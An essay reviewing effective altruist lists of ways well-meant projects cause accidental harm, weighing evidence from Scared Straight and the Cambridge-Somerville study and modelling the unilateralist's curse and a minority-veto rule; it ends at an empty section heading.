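# Warnings about accidental harm in effective altruist career advice

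## What the lists say and where they came from

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. From 2018 on, several of the movement's advisers and funders published lists of ways well-meaning people can set back the cause they want to help. The lists are meant for people about to choose a field, found an organisation or apply for a grant. Most entries describe how the harm happens, such as when a newcomer misjudges a delicate matter, one group's public failure damages the reputation of everyone in its field, or a mediocre project deters a better one.

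All of the lists rest on the idea that the conditions that let people do more good also let them do more harm. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, urges its readers to work on problems that are important and that few people work on. The best-known list, 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, starts from the observation that mistakes on such problems do more harm. Setting back work on an important problem is worse than setting back work on a trivial one, and in a neglected field a single entrant has more influence over the field's direction. People with more personal influence can also do more damage, whereas a novelist whom nobody will publish has at worst wasted some time. 80,000 Hours maintains that in certain fields the possible damage can match or exceed the possible good.

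Leverage magnifies good work as much as bad, so if it were the only consideration, a person who expects to do more good than harm should still enter the neglected field. Justifying a warning requires the further claim that people overlook the harms more easily than the benefits, and much of each list is an attempt to show how that could happen.

### Harm compared with what

*Accidental harm*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines the term as harm from the unforeseen effects of an attempt to do good. "Unforeseen" has to mean unforeseen by the person who acted, because the 80,000 Hours list opens with mistakes that a more competent person would have seen coming. The list expressly excludes sound decisions that end badly through bad luck. It also excludes cases where someone solves a problem and only later finds that the solution was a bad thing to have.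 That leaves, roughly, harm that better judgement or advice could have prevented.

A downside risk is the chance that a project will do accidental harm, leaving things worse than if nobody had tried it. Michael Aird, a researcher who collected writing on the subject, treated the two terms as one topic. A project that fails without making things worse does not count as harmful. 80,000 Hours uses this distinction when it tells readers how to take criticism of a plan. It considers a colleague's view that the plan is useless little reason to drop it, but a good reason if a trustworthy colleague is convinced that the plan will do harm.

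Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The difference is the person's counterfactual impact. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who comes across a seriously injured pedestrian, announces that he knows first aid and starts giving it. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that somebody has taken charge and does not call. The student's first aid may well leave the pedestrian better off than no care would have, but if he had not stepped in, an experienced doctor would have treated the pedestrian.

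Suppose the pedestrian has a 50 per cent chance of survival without treatment, 60 per cent with the student's first aid and 80 per cent with proper medical care. The student can truthfully say he raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but his counterfactual impact is a loss of twenty. Even this simple case is hard to judge, as 80,000 Hours concedes, because the ambulance was free to go to somebody in a worse state.

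80,000 Hours thinks this kind of hidden harm is "probably quite common and hard to detect". If it is hard to detect, few people have detected it, so the belief that it is common must rest on something other than a count of cases.

### The article by Wiblin and Lempel

Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel wrote the article for 80,000 Hours. The EA Forum dates it to 16 October 2018, which agrees with the month in 80,000 Hours' own archive. Its six categories run from the most obvious to the least:

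1. **Lack of expertise or poor judgement.** Someone takes on a hard project and makes the problem worse. The unilateralist's curse also comes under this heading: when any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic decides, so harmful actions happen too often.
2. **Reputational harm.** Outsiders hold one person's mistakes against the whole field.
3. **Resource diversion.** A project takes up money, staff or attention that would otherwise have gone somewhere better.
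4. **Locking in suboptimal choices.** An early name, message or strategy persists after people have learned of better ones.
5. **Crowding out.** The announcement of a project discourages others from starting the same thing.
6. **Other coordination problems.** Newcomers make it harder for everybody in a field to keep in step.

The coordination category is easy to overlook because the newcomer may be doing nothing wrong. 80,000 Hours argues that each person who joins a field requires others to spend time coordinating with them. Much cooperation also depends on trust, which is hard to maintain in a group that is large or whose members keep changing. Even a recruit who does good work makes coordination harder, so a small cause should be more selective about growth than the recruit's own output would suggest.

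80,000 Hours lists information hazards, the risks of spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, under misjudgement rather than under their own heading. It treats them as a mistake novices can make because they do not yet know which facts in their field are sensitive. That classification is open to question, because an expert who knows exactly how sensitive a finding is can still face a hard choice about publishing it.

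80,000 Hours does not regard these dangers as equally serious everywhere. It calls the fields where they matter most "fragile", and expects unintended harm to cluster where one or more of the following holds:

- the field has no settled reputation or direction;
- feedback is poor, so that people cannot tell whether they are succeeding;
- experts do not agree, the problem is hard to measure, and outsiders judge it by the people who work on it;
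- the work involves conflict with another group, which could use one person's mistakes against everybody;
- people in the field may uncover or spread sensitive information;
- things are going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock is likelier to hurt than to help.

80,000 Hours rates global health as relatively safe because the field is enormous, people generally accept it as legitimate, its reputation is already established, and its workers can often measure success. Efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction lack most of these protections, and 80,000 Hours suspects that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest work it recommends.

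The signs of fragility point to different problems. The same mistake has larger effects in a young field because the field is easier to knock off course. Poor feedback lets a mistake go on for longer before anyone notices, though it doesn't make the mistake larger. Sensitive information hardly matters except for one mechanism on the list. A field can therefore be fragile in some of these ways but not others, and someone deciding whether to enter it would want to know which. 80,000 Hours expects these features to make a field fragile but gives no data to support this.

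Seven precautions follow. The simplest is to strike out any option that might do great damage and take the best of what is left. The reasoning behind it is that a plan with large costs and still larger benefits is a good plan only if the estimates are right, and they are probably wrong somewhere. But 80,000 Hours admits that the options with the most promise are often the ones with the worst downsides, and for people in that position it has six further pieces of advice:

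- avoid pursuing one goal so hard that everything less measurable suffers;
- give weight to other people's judgement, above all when they expect harm;
- acquire training, contacts and advisers first;
- keep to cooperative norms such as honesty;
- match the project to one's abilities;
- avoid steps that are hard to reverse, rapid growth among them.

80,000 Hours generally recommends one to three years of training in an area before higher-stakes or independent work, and longer for technical subjects. The drawback is that problems keep developing while people prepare for them, and 80,000 Hours makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19.

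That exception is one sign that the current text is a revision. Another is its mention of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, described his money-making as effective altruism and faced fraud charges in December 2022. 80,000 Hours' *New article*, the October 2018 announcement, quotes the original introduction, which already included the count of six and the argument from importance and neglect. Wiblin and Lempel emphasized the first people to enter a field, who shape its reputation, affect how likely others are to join, and make early decisions with lasting effects. The quoted passage does not include the point about personal influence or the statement that the possible harm can exceed the possible good.

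The precautions changed as well. Giving Compass, a service for donors, reprinted part of an earlier version, which said that preparing for complicated areas could take "five years or more". The current version says only that it can take longer. The reprint also includes a since-removed paragraph in which Wiblin and Lempel warned that nobody can anticipate all the pitfalls alone, because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and told readers to find mentors before any risky project in a fragile field. Some of that survives in the current advice to gather advisers. Judging by these fragments, the revision emphasizes the danger somewhat more and is a little less exact about how long to wait.

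### A talk, a funder's list and a page of notes

Eleven days after the article appeared, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer, who both worked for effective altruist organisations, spoke on the same subject at EA Global in London, part of the movement's main conference series. Dalton asked whether there is any general reason to expect a project's less visible effects to be bad rather than good, which the point about leverage does not settle. He said that a couple of days earlier he could not see one, but conversations at the conference had changed his mind, and he gave two reasons to expect bad effects.

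One was the unilateralist's curse, and the other was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Dalton argued that effective altruism was doing unusually well for a social movement, so a random act was more likely to harm it than help it. The last of 80,000 Hours' marks of a fragile field is based on the same idea. The argument is weak because it applies to random disturbances, and a project that somebody has planned and discussed with colleagues is not random. It also assumes that the movement is doing unusually well, which people inside a movement are badly placed to judge.

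Dalton and Vollmer went on to give a longer and less tidy list than 80,000 Hours. They warned that a project can miss its goal or achieve the opposite, and that a careful message can lose its qualifications as it passes from person to person, which they called low-fidelity communication. They also listed reputation hazards, information hazards, and several opportunity costs: a project uses money and staff, takes effort to coordinate, and occupies a place that somebody better might have filled.

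They also described what they called drift. People in the movement decide what to work on partly by looking at what others worked on the year before. A project at the edge of what seems sensible may lead someone to try something slightly less sensible the next year, and after enough years the movement is doing things that nobody would have chosen at the outset. Their examples were hypothetical, and Vollmer added that a change of direction can be good if somebody has discovered something important.

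They used "attention hazards" to mean the drain on senior people's time. Their example was a group called Intentional Insights, whose spam-like marketing kept staff at large organisations busy working out how to persuade it to stop. The term more often means an information hazard in which the harm comes from pointing people to an idea, whether or not anyone reveals the details.

Unlike the other lists, theirs came with a matching account of good side effects. People who start projects learn skills, and the whole movement learns which strategies work. A well-run charity makes donors more favourable towards the next one. "Positive lock-in" occurs when the first person to speak publicly about an idea does it well and sets the tone for those who follow.

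Grantmakers have a practical reason to draw up such lists, because they can decline to fund projects they think are harmful. Asya Bergal wrote one for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports work on the long-term future, including AI safety. She named six kinds of project that could do active harm. Some speed up a dangerous technology without speeding up safety work by more. Others, which she considered fairly rare, put a team into a role that the next team to come along would have filled better. Others approach policymakers carelessly, give a bad first impression of longtermists (people who regard improving the far future as a moral priority), or risk controversy and bad press. A sixth kind makes an audience less willing to hear or help people who later come with a similar request. Bergal did not think that most projects would be harmful.

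Aird had written about these risks since at least February 2020, when he published *Mapping downside risks and information hazards*. His list, *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*, is a set of quick notes for fellows of the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, a research programme for people new to the field. It covers bad policies that become permanent, information hazards, and other ways of advancing risky research, such as making a technical area look exciting. It also covers issues that turn partisan, bad first impressions, and misleading or unappealing framings that stick. His notes include a second, overlapping list by Bergal on work with policymakers. One danger she described is that a project "takes up the space", so that later people with long-term concerns must go through it or coordinate with it.

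The oddest entry in Aird's notes is that a topic may attract more people. The few who cared about it first then lose the outsized influence they can have in a niche. Aird had in mind newcomers with selfish or reckless intentions, but also anyone whose intentions and reasoning are merely average. A campaigner would call this success, and whether it counts as harm depends on how much one trusts the small group that was already there.

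### The lists side by side

| Mechanism | 80,000 Hours | Dalton and Vollmer | Bergal for the LTFF | Aird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement and acting alone | Lack of expertise or poor judgement; unilateralist's curse | Missing the primary goal; unilateralist's curse | Careless work with policymakers | Unilateralist's curse |
| Reputational damage | Reputational harm | Reputation hazards | Controversy or bad press; bad first impression | Bad first impression |
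| Poisoning the well | Under reputational harm | — | Poisoning the well | Poisoning the well |
| Information hazards | Under misjudgement | Information hazards | — | Information hazards |
| Lock-in | Suboptimal choices | Low-fidelity communication | Policy decisions that are hard to reverse | Sticky framings; bad policies |
| Crowding out and diversion | Crowding out; resource diversion | First-mover effects; taking up resources | A worse team than the next | — |
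| Coordination | Other coordination problems | Coordination costs; senior staff time | — | — |
| Change in the field's people or aims | — | Drift | — | More attention and players |
| Faster risky technology | — | — | Acceleration without matching safety | Advancing risky research |
| Partisanship | — | — | — | Polarising issues |

The lists differ more in their terms than in their ideas. The LTFF list and Aird use "poisoning the well" for much the same thing that 80,000 Hours describes among its reputational harms. In the 80,000 Hours example, a fundraiser with a half-considered plan visits every rich donor who might be interested, and the donors then become less likely to meet anyone with a similar idea. Vollmer used "lock-in" for cases where founding a national group makes a second founder less likely to come forward, which 80,000 Hours would call crowding out. The two lists from October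 2018 don't include speeding up a dangerous technology. That harm differs from most of the others because it results from the work succeeding.

The lists overlap, but they are not independent evidence. Their authors moved in the same small community, Dalton picked up his general argument from other people at the conference, and Aird described his notes as mostly a collection of ideas already in circulation. Later copies add even less evidence. Christians for Impact's *How Good Intentions Can Backfire (And How to Avoid It)* (2024) repeats six dangers and seven precautions, often word for word, from another careers adviser, Probably Good, which it credits as its source. It adds David and Goliath and leaves out the sentences on extinction risk and AI policy. Four lists that share an entry show that the idea was popular in effective altruism, but not how often the harm occurs.

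### The wrong readers

In the 2018 introduction that 80,000 Hours quoted, Wiblin and Lempel wrote that cautious people would be the most likely to take such warnings to heart, though they need them least. 80,000 Hours kept this sentence in the revised text and added that one of its biggest concerns is discouraging people from starting valuable projects.

The worry is serious because a list of accidental harms could itself cause harm. If careful people read it and abandon some of their plans while reckless people ignore it, fewer projects go ahead, and those that do are worse on average. 80,000 Hours describes a related failure in its account of crowding out, in which a qualified person spots a gap but does nothing, assuming that somebody else is handling it or that somebody better will come along.

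The other authors also guarded against this. Dalton and Vollmer complained that any discussion of the subject tends to get reduced to "do projects" or "don't do projects", and said that listeners who expected to coordinate well with others should probably go ahead. Dalton's glib version was that being in the room was already a good sign. Aird wrote that his list was no reason to avoid policy work or large-scale communications, and that some policy work should already be happening, with more over time. These reassurances may have helped, but they rely on readers to judge whether they are careful, and careless readers are likely to get that wrong.

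### Two kinds of evidence

Evidence for any of these mechanisms can be direct or by analogy. Direct evidence shows that the mechanism operated in effective altruism or AI safety. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that its early publicity for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, created a public image that later corrections failed to change. Evidence by analogy shows the mechanism operating in another setting, such as medicine, charity or science. One example, used by both 80,000 Hours and Dalton and Vollmer, is Scared Straight, a programme that was meant to reduce crime but increased it.

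Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Direct cases are few, the people who report them often took part in them, and there is usually no comparison. 80,000 Hours says of lock-in that nobody gets to see how the alternatives would have turned out. Evidence from other settings can be far better measured, with control groups and large samples, but it applies only to the extent that whatever produces the harm is similar in both settings. An evaluator can count the outcomes of a crime programme, but mostly can't do so for a meeting with a legislator.

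Many of the examples in the lists are invented. 80,000 Hours made up the medical student to explain a concept, and the fundraiser who puts off donors is also imaginary. Such stories show how a harm could happen, but they aren't evidence of how often it does.

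## Misjudgement and acting alone

Nobody knows how often well-meant programmes do harm, because estimating a rate would require trial results from a representative sample, and most programmes are never trialled. The warnings rely instead on a few programmes that researchers found had backfired. 80,000 Hours calls one of these, Scared Straight, its "go-to example" of a harmful social programme.

### Two programmes that backfired

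Scared Straight began in the 1970s in a New Jersey prison. Inmates serving life sentences gave visiting teenagers an aggressive account of prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder, hoping to frighten them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed within the law for three months after a visit, but it gave no figures for similar teenagers who had not gone. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme. It was very cheap, it appealed to people who wanted to get tough on crime, and it gave prisoners a way to be useful.

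Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials of prison visits, dating from 1967 to 1992. Each trial assigned teenagers to a visit or to nothing, either at random or by a near equivalent such as taking every other name. The review's Cochrane edition, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013), reports 946 participants, almost all male.

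Seven of the trials recorded what share of each group went on to offend. In these, the odds of offending were 1.72 times as high for those who had visited a prison, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62. If 40 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 53 in 100 would have offended after one.

Most of the trials were too small to prove much alone, and only two of the seven found an increase that chance would not easily explain. The largest increase was in New Jersey, where 41 per cent of the visitors offended within six months against 11 per cent of the others, but three of the eleven participating agencies had assigned cases incorrectly. Without that trial, the ratio fell to 1.47 and the interval only just excluded no effect. When Petrosino and colleagues also removed a Michigan trial that had dropped everyone who failed to turn up, the ratio went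 back to 1.68.

Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2020) reached a milder conclusion in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, which combined 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant effect on offending in either direction. A later re-examination of psychological treatments with a reputation for harm supported the conclusion that the programme does harm, according to the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* (2021). The programme probably increased crime, and the evidence that it failed to reduce crime is stronger.

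The people closest to such programmes had little chance of noticing the harm. In a California trial, 81 per cent of participants were rearrested within a year, compared with 67 per cent of the control group, yet the participants' attitudes came out better on all eight measures. After the results appeared, California ended the evaluation but continued the programme.

The harm from the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study took much longer to emerge. Richard Clark Cabot, a Harvard physician, launched the study in the 1930s to prevent delinquency among boys in two towns near Boston. Half of the 506 boys received about five years of counselling and other help, and each was matched with a boy who received none. Some boys had a reputation for being difficult and others were ordinary.

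In *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, McCord (1978) traced the men through court, hospital and other records three decades after the programme ended. Participants tended to say it had helped them. But compared with the controls, more of them had committed at least two crimes, more showed signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and they held less prestigious jobs. They were also more likely to have died before 35, according to Northeastern University, where the study's current director works.

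*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* reports that earlier follow-ups, in 1948 and 1956, had found no effect on crime. A funder who checked at either date would have concluded that the money was wasted, but would not have suspected harm. Welsh (2022), in a profile of the study, sees it as a reason for long follow-ups in crime prevention generally.

McCord's result has weaknesses. She compared the two groups on many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance, and her analysis did not always keep the matched pairs together. But most of the differences she reported are in the same direction, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute them to the kind of boy who joined.

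Neither case has an agreed explanation. Petrosino and colleagues note that the evaluators of Scared Straight had not collected the data needed to find out why it backfired. One popular theory is that troubled teenagers in a group encourage each other's bad behaviour. Weiss, Caron and colleagues doubted this in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, arguing that friends outside treatment have far more influence than what happens in a session. Without an explanation, nobody can say whether projects in other fields share whatever caused the harm.

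### Projects that nobody measures

The trials show that a plausible, popular programme can leave people worse off while its staff and beneficiaries believe it works. This is a useful warning for work on the long-term future, where impressions and testimonials are often the only feedback.

They give less support to 80,000 Hours' diagnosis, which places Scared Straight among mistakes that "someone with greater competence would have foreseen". It is not obvious that anyone would have foreseen the failure, since the programme was based on ordinary deterrence theory and it took control groups to expose the problem. If that is right, the lesson is to measure results, and extra training for the founders might have changed nothing.

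The trials can't show how often programmes cause accidental harm either. Writers on the subject chose these two programmes as examples because they backfired, which leaves out programmes that helped or had no effect. The nine trials of prison visits also tested much the same idea.

Harm is also hard to detect in small samples. Researchers needed trials with almost a thousand participants to find the harm from Scared Straight, and they still disagree about it. An organisation that briefs legislators on AI may hold only a few dozen meetings. If it made matters worse by a similar proportion, nobody could tell. So the lack of reported damage from AI policy work is weak evidence that the work is safe, although it is not evidence of damage.

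There is little direct evidence on plain misjudgement, and the harm it describes seems mild. 80,000 Hours admits that it made several beginner's errors in its early years, including hiring too quickly, putting marketing ahead of a product that people wanted, and taking on too many things. By its own account, most of these only slowed it down and left no lasting problem for effective altruism. An organisation is not the best judge of its own mistakes, but most new organisations could report similar ones.

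### How large the harm can be

Hiring too fast does too little harm to support the claim that the possible damage can match or exceed the possible good. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea make the most general argument for that claim in a paper on counterproductive altruism. Effective altruists often hold that the best projects do ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much good as the average one. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for believing in a heavy tail of very good projects are equally reasons to believe in a heavy tail of very bad ones.

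Effective altruists point to a handful of spectacular successes, but history has spectacular failures as well. They also say that charity is an inefficient market in which nobody has taken the best opportunities, and the same inefficiency would let the worst ones survive. Kokotajlo and Oprea add three arguments of their own. A project that displaces a better attempt at a big goal does as much harm as it might have done good. Someone who knows nothing about a project's effects should allow for values across many orders of magnitude. A project's effect is typically the product of many separate factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes each of them, and products of many independent factors tend to be heavy-tailed.

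Kokotajlo and Oprea's conclusion applies to whole classes of project as well as to single ones. Suppose that 99 projects of some type each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm. The average project then does about one unit of harm. Judging the class by its best member, as the philosopher William MacAskill had suggested, would miss this. They also conclude, more hopefully, that stopping someone else's disastrous project can be one of the best things a person does.

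The argument from multiplication is weaker than it looks, because multiplying positive numbers always gives a positive number. It can explain why some projects matter enormously, but not why any of them do harm. To explain a heavy left tail, it must also assume that the factor determining whether a project helps or harms can be negative even when the other factors are large. Whether a project will help or harm is usually clear in advance for a drug or a bed net, but may well be unclear for a campaign to regulate AI.

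AI safety offers at least one possible case of extreme accidental harm. A reader of Kokotajlo and Oprea's paper observed that two or three of the leading AI companies grew out of concern about AI safety, so people worried about AI may have helped to speed up its development. Another reader answered that without those companies the same staff might be working at Google or Meta, with less of a safety culture. Founding the companies did enormous accidental harm if the first reader is right, but may have been beneficial if the second is. The two agree on the facts but disagree about what would have happened without the companies.

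Jan Kulveit, a researcher in the effective altruism community, made a related point about start-ups. Most fail, but a failed start-up seldom does much net harm, so investors can back many of them and hope for one "unicorn", a company worth over a billion dollars. Kulveit argued that projects meant to influence the long-term future also include anti-unicorns, which can do damage many orders of magnitude larger than the project itself. He thought the most harmful might be run by competent teams that achieve their goals and change the world in a way that is wrong but not obviously so. If so, trying many things to see what works is a poor policy, and so is backing whichever team executes best.

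The contrast with start-ups is inexact, because limited liability caps only the investor's loss, and a company can do a great deal of damage to everybody else whether it fails or succeeds. An altruistic funder is supposed to count that damage, while a commercial investor mostly isn't. Kulveit's point therefore holds as a claim about whose losses to count, but it doesn't show how common anti-unicorns are. When somebody in the same discussion asked for examples, one person replied that it would be possible to list perhaps ten projects or actions with large risks, but that the list would cause controversy and do little good. That reason is understandable, but without the list readers have no cases to check.

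Even if we accept that new projects act like random disturbances, Max Dalton's argument from regression to the mean shows only that they tend to do harm, not how much. A small project that pulls a movement slightly back towards the average does only slight harm.

80,000 Hours uses the same statistical idea in another way, which seems sounder. When someone ranks many options, the top one is there partly because it is good and partly because they have overestimated it. Suppose the true values of projects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a person's estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. A project estimated to be worth 1 is then worth 0.5 on average and has about a 24 per cent chance of being harmful. So the best-looking plan is usually worse than it looks, but it is still worth doing unless the average plan does harm or the bad outcomes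 are much larger than the good ones. The regression argument does not establish either of these conditions.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), has said that for somebody making a serious effort to do good, the chance that the work doesn't matter is typically far more important than the chance that it does harm. Someone had asked him to imagine that a century from now his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to say what had gone wrong. He answered that he might have persuaded people of false conclusions, given cover to irresponsible projects, hastened the arrival of dangerous AI, or got in the way of better researchers.

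His reason is that changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, so people rarely do it by accident. He thought that effective altruists who worry about large downsides were often "making a huge quantitative error". Still, he guessed that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions leave the world worse in the end, because every action has long chains of unpredictable consequences. He also accepted that the average project in the world has negative effects that are fairly large relative to its positive ones. His disagreement was about the predictable side effects that people cite as reasons to hold back.

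Speeding up AI was his main example. Even if he worked full-time to push the field forward, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he is a much larger part of the safety work. To use invented numbers, suppose a safety researcher does a hundredth of all useful safety work and accidentally advances AI as much as one of ten thousand full-time developers. The accidental harm outweighs the good only if the developers together do more than a hundred times as much harm as all the safety work does good.

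Two replies to Christiano have some force. One was that AI is itself something a person might build to help the world but that could turn out very badly, so people who work in or near the field should be careful. The other disputed his use of headcount. If safety researchers are right about where AI is going, they probably understand something important that most developers have missed, so one of them could advance the field by more than one person's share.

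Christiano also made exceptions for people who are trying to gain political power or influence, or whose plans would undermine other people's plans, saying that the numbers are different in those cases. He was also sympathetic to extreme caution in biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better. He did not exempt policy work in general, and named it alongside AI as an area where the feared side effects seldom matter much. This conflicts with 80,000 Hours' fears about AI policy, though the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because much lobbying seeks influence and opposes someone else's plans.

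Kulveit's worry and Christiano's objection can also both be right, since Kulveit meant harm from projects that achieve their aims, while Christiano meant harmful side effects. Christiano's demand for an estimate seems hard to meet for a researcher who publishes ordinary technical work, but it is easier to meet for a campaign whose success would commit a government to a policy.

### The unilateralist's curse

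A group can do harm even when nobody in it is careless or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a simple model of the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Any member of a group can start a project alone. The project has a true value V, which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Nobody knows V, so each person makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

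Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. For a harmful project, the chance that one person wrongly approves is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The second number rises towards 1 as N grows. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the decision depends only on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

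One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing a dangerous finding also fits the pattern, since one scientist can release what all the others would have kept secret.

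Suppose ten people independently judge a harmful project with a true value of −1, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16 per cent chance of approving it. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.841 to the power of ten, or about 18 per cent, so there is about an 82 per cent chance that at least one approves and goes ahead. If the project needed six votes out of ten, it would pass about 0.2 per cent of the time.

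The curse is strongest for mildly bad projects. With ten judges, a project worth −0.5 finds a supporter more than 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for a project worth −2 and only about 1 per cent for one worth −3. In this model, people rarely mistake a disaster for a good project. This is in tension with the heavy left tail, and writers who invoke both the curse and the tail should explain how they fit together. A catastrophe is likely to find a supporter among ten well-meaning people only if their errors grow with the stakes. That may be true for new technologies, where nobody has a track record of judging the largest effects, but it is an extra assumption.

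Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic works in reverse when any one person can block a project. The most pessimistic judge then decides, and too few good projects happen. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council and the Norse giantess whose refusal to weep for the god Baldr kept him in the underworld. If the project's true value is +1, the chance that at least one of ten judges thinks it harmful is again 82 per cent. A funder that lets any one adviser veto a grant would reject most of its good applications this way.

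Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this problem. People can pool their information, though sharing it may be dangerous and they may still disagree afterwards. They can discount their own enthusiasm on the assumption that they are the most optimistic person in the group. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone applies the same threshold, then each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. They can also leave the decision to somebody else. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work, because height has nothing to do with optimism. A majority vote does better, since it follows the middle of the group's estimates, and where a real vote is impossible, people can imagine how one would go.

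Direct experimental tests of the curse appear to be lacking. The nearest evidence concerns voting. Earlier theory and experiments found that requiring unanimity was a poor way to combine what committee members know, but *A rationale for unanimity in committees* describes an exception. When members also have a personal stake in how they vote, unanimity can encourage them to share information honestly, because each is equally responsible for the result. The paper reports a laboratory experiment that supported this. Research on whether groups judge better than individuals is mixed, with some studies finding that a group beats its most skilled member and others that it does no better than individuals, or worse. Nobody disputes the mathematics behind the curse, but how closely real groups resemble the model is mostly guesswork.

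### Testing the minority rule

To guard against the unilateralist's curse, 80,000 Hours advises people with a risky plan to show it to others who know the field, try to agree on its value, and drop it if "a significant minority thinks it'll cause a significant negative impact". This is stricter than the same article's earlier advice to hold back only if most of the field would disagree.

Suppose that three out of ten people count as a significant minority, and that anyone who estimates that the project's value is below zero objects. A harmful project worth −1 then has almost no chance of going ahead, but a good project worth +1 is blocked about 20 per cent of the time. A single veto would block the good project 82 per cent of the time, and a majority vote would block it roughly 1 per cent of the time.

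The real rule sets a higher bar than this, since it counts only colleagues who expect the plan to do significant harm, not those who expect slight harm or no effect. If "significant" means an estimated value below −1, only about 2 per cent of judges would object to the good project, and three or more of the ten would do so about once in 800 cases. The bad project would still meet at least three such objections about 95 per cent of the time. On these figures the rule looks well designed, because it stops nearly all the harmful projects and hardly any of the good ones.

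It looks less impressive when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the variance in each judge's error comes from a source that all ten share, such as a report they have all read. The table compares the rules with and without this shared source of error.

| Rule | Bad project (−1) not stopped, independent errors | Good project (+1) blocked, independent errors | Bad project not stopped, shared errors | Good project blocked, shared errors |
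|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may go ahead | 82% | under 0.1% | 54% | 0.5% |
| Anyone may veto | under 0.1% | 82% | 0.5% | 54% |
| Six of ten must approve | 0.2% | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| Three who expect any harm can stop it | under 0.1% | 20% | 3% | 24% |
| Three who expect significant harm can stop it | 5% | 0.1% | 27% | 2% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because ten people who think alike are less likely to include one who is far too optimistic. But they also weaken the remedies. With shared errors, the minority rule misses the bad project 27 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. If all ten people make exactly the same error, asking the other nine adds nothing. Bostrom and colleagues say that majority voting corrects the group's biases only if individual biases are at least partly independent.

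The condition is hard to meet in effective altruism, because the people a newcomer would naturally consult have often read the same essays, attended the same conferences and taken money from the same funders. Agreement among ten of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views independently. Someone applying the rule should probably put more effort into finding two or three advisers outside the movement who know the subject than into reaching a tenth inside it.

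It is also hard to decide whom to consult. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among people able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means, so the voters will tend to be enthusiasts. They also consider including everyone the project would affect. For AI policy that is nearly everybody, so the rule doesn't help in deciding whose objections to count.

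Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, which is a difficulty for any rule against acting when most others disagree. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. Such a rule would have required him to keep quiet. They reply that these successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a wider group of voters might have backed him.

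Ignaz Semmelweis is a better test case because 80,000 Hours itself cites him. In 1847 he realised that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply, but after misunderstandings and hospital politics his colleagues came to see him as a crank and dropped the practice, and thousands of patients died. 80,000 Hours concludes that he should have communicated better and kept up good relations. One could equally say that the other doctors' judgements were correlated, so they shared the same error. The minority rule might still have let him continue if his colleagues thought handwashing was pointless but not dangerous, whereas a rule that counted every sceptic would have stopped him.

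How much good the rule does also depends on how reluctant people already are to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if a group already discourages independent action too much, telling its members to conform makes matters worse. People in effective altruism have disagreed about whether their movement is too cautious or not cautious enough. In the discussion of Kulveit's argument, one participant said that warnings like these had at some point been reduced to the slogan that projects fail and are dangerous, and that some valuable work never happened as a result. Another thought that people had perhaps once given the risks too much weight but now gave them too little, and that many wanted to move fast.

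## Reputational damage to a cause

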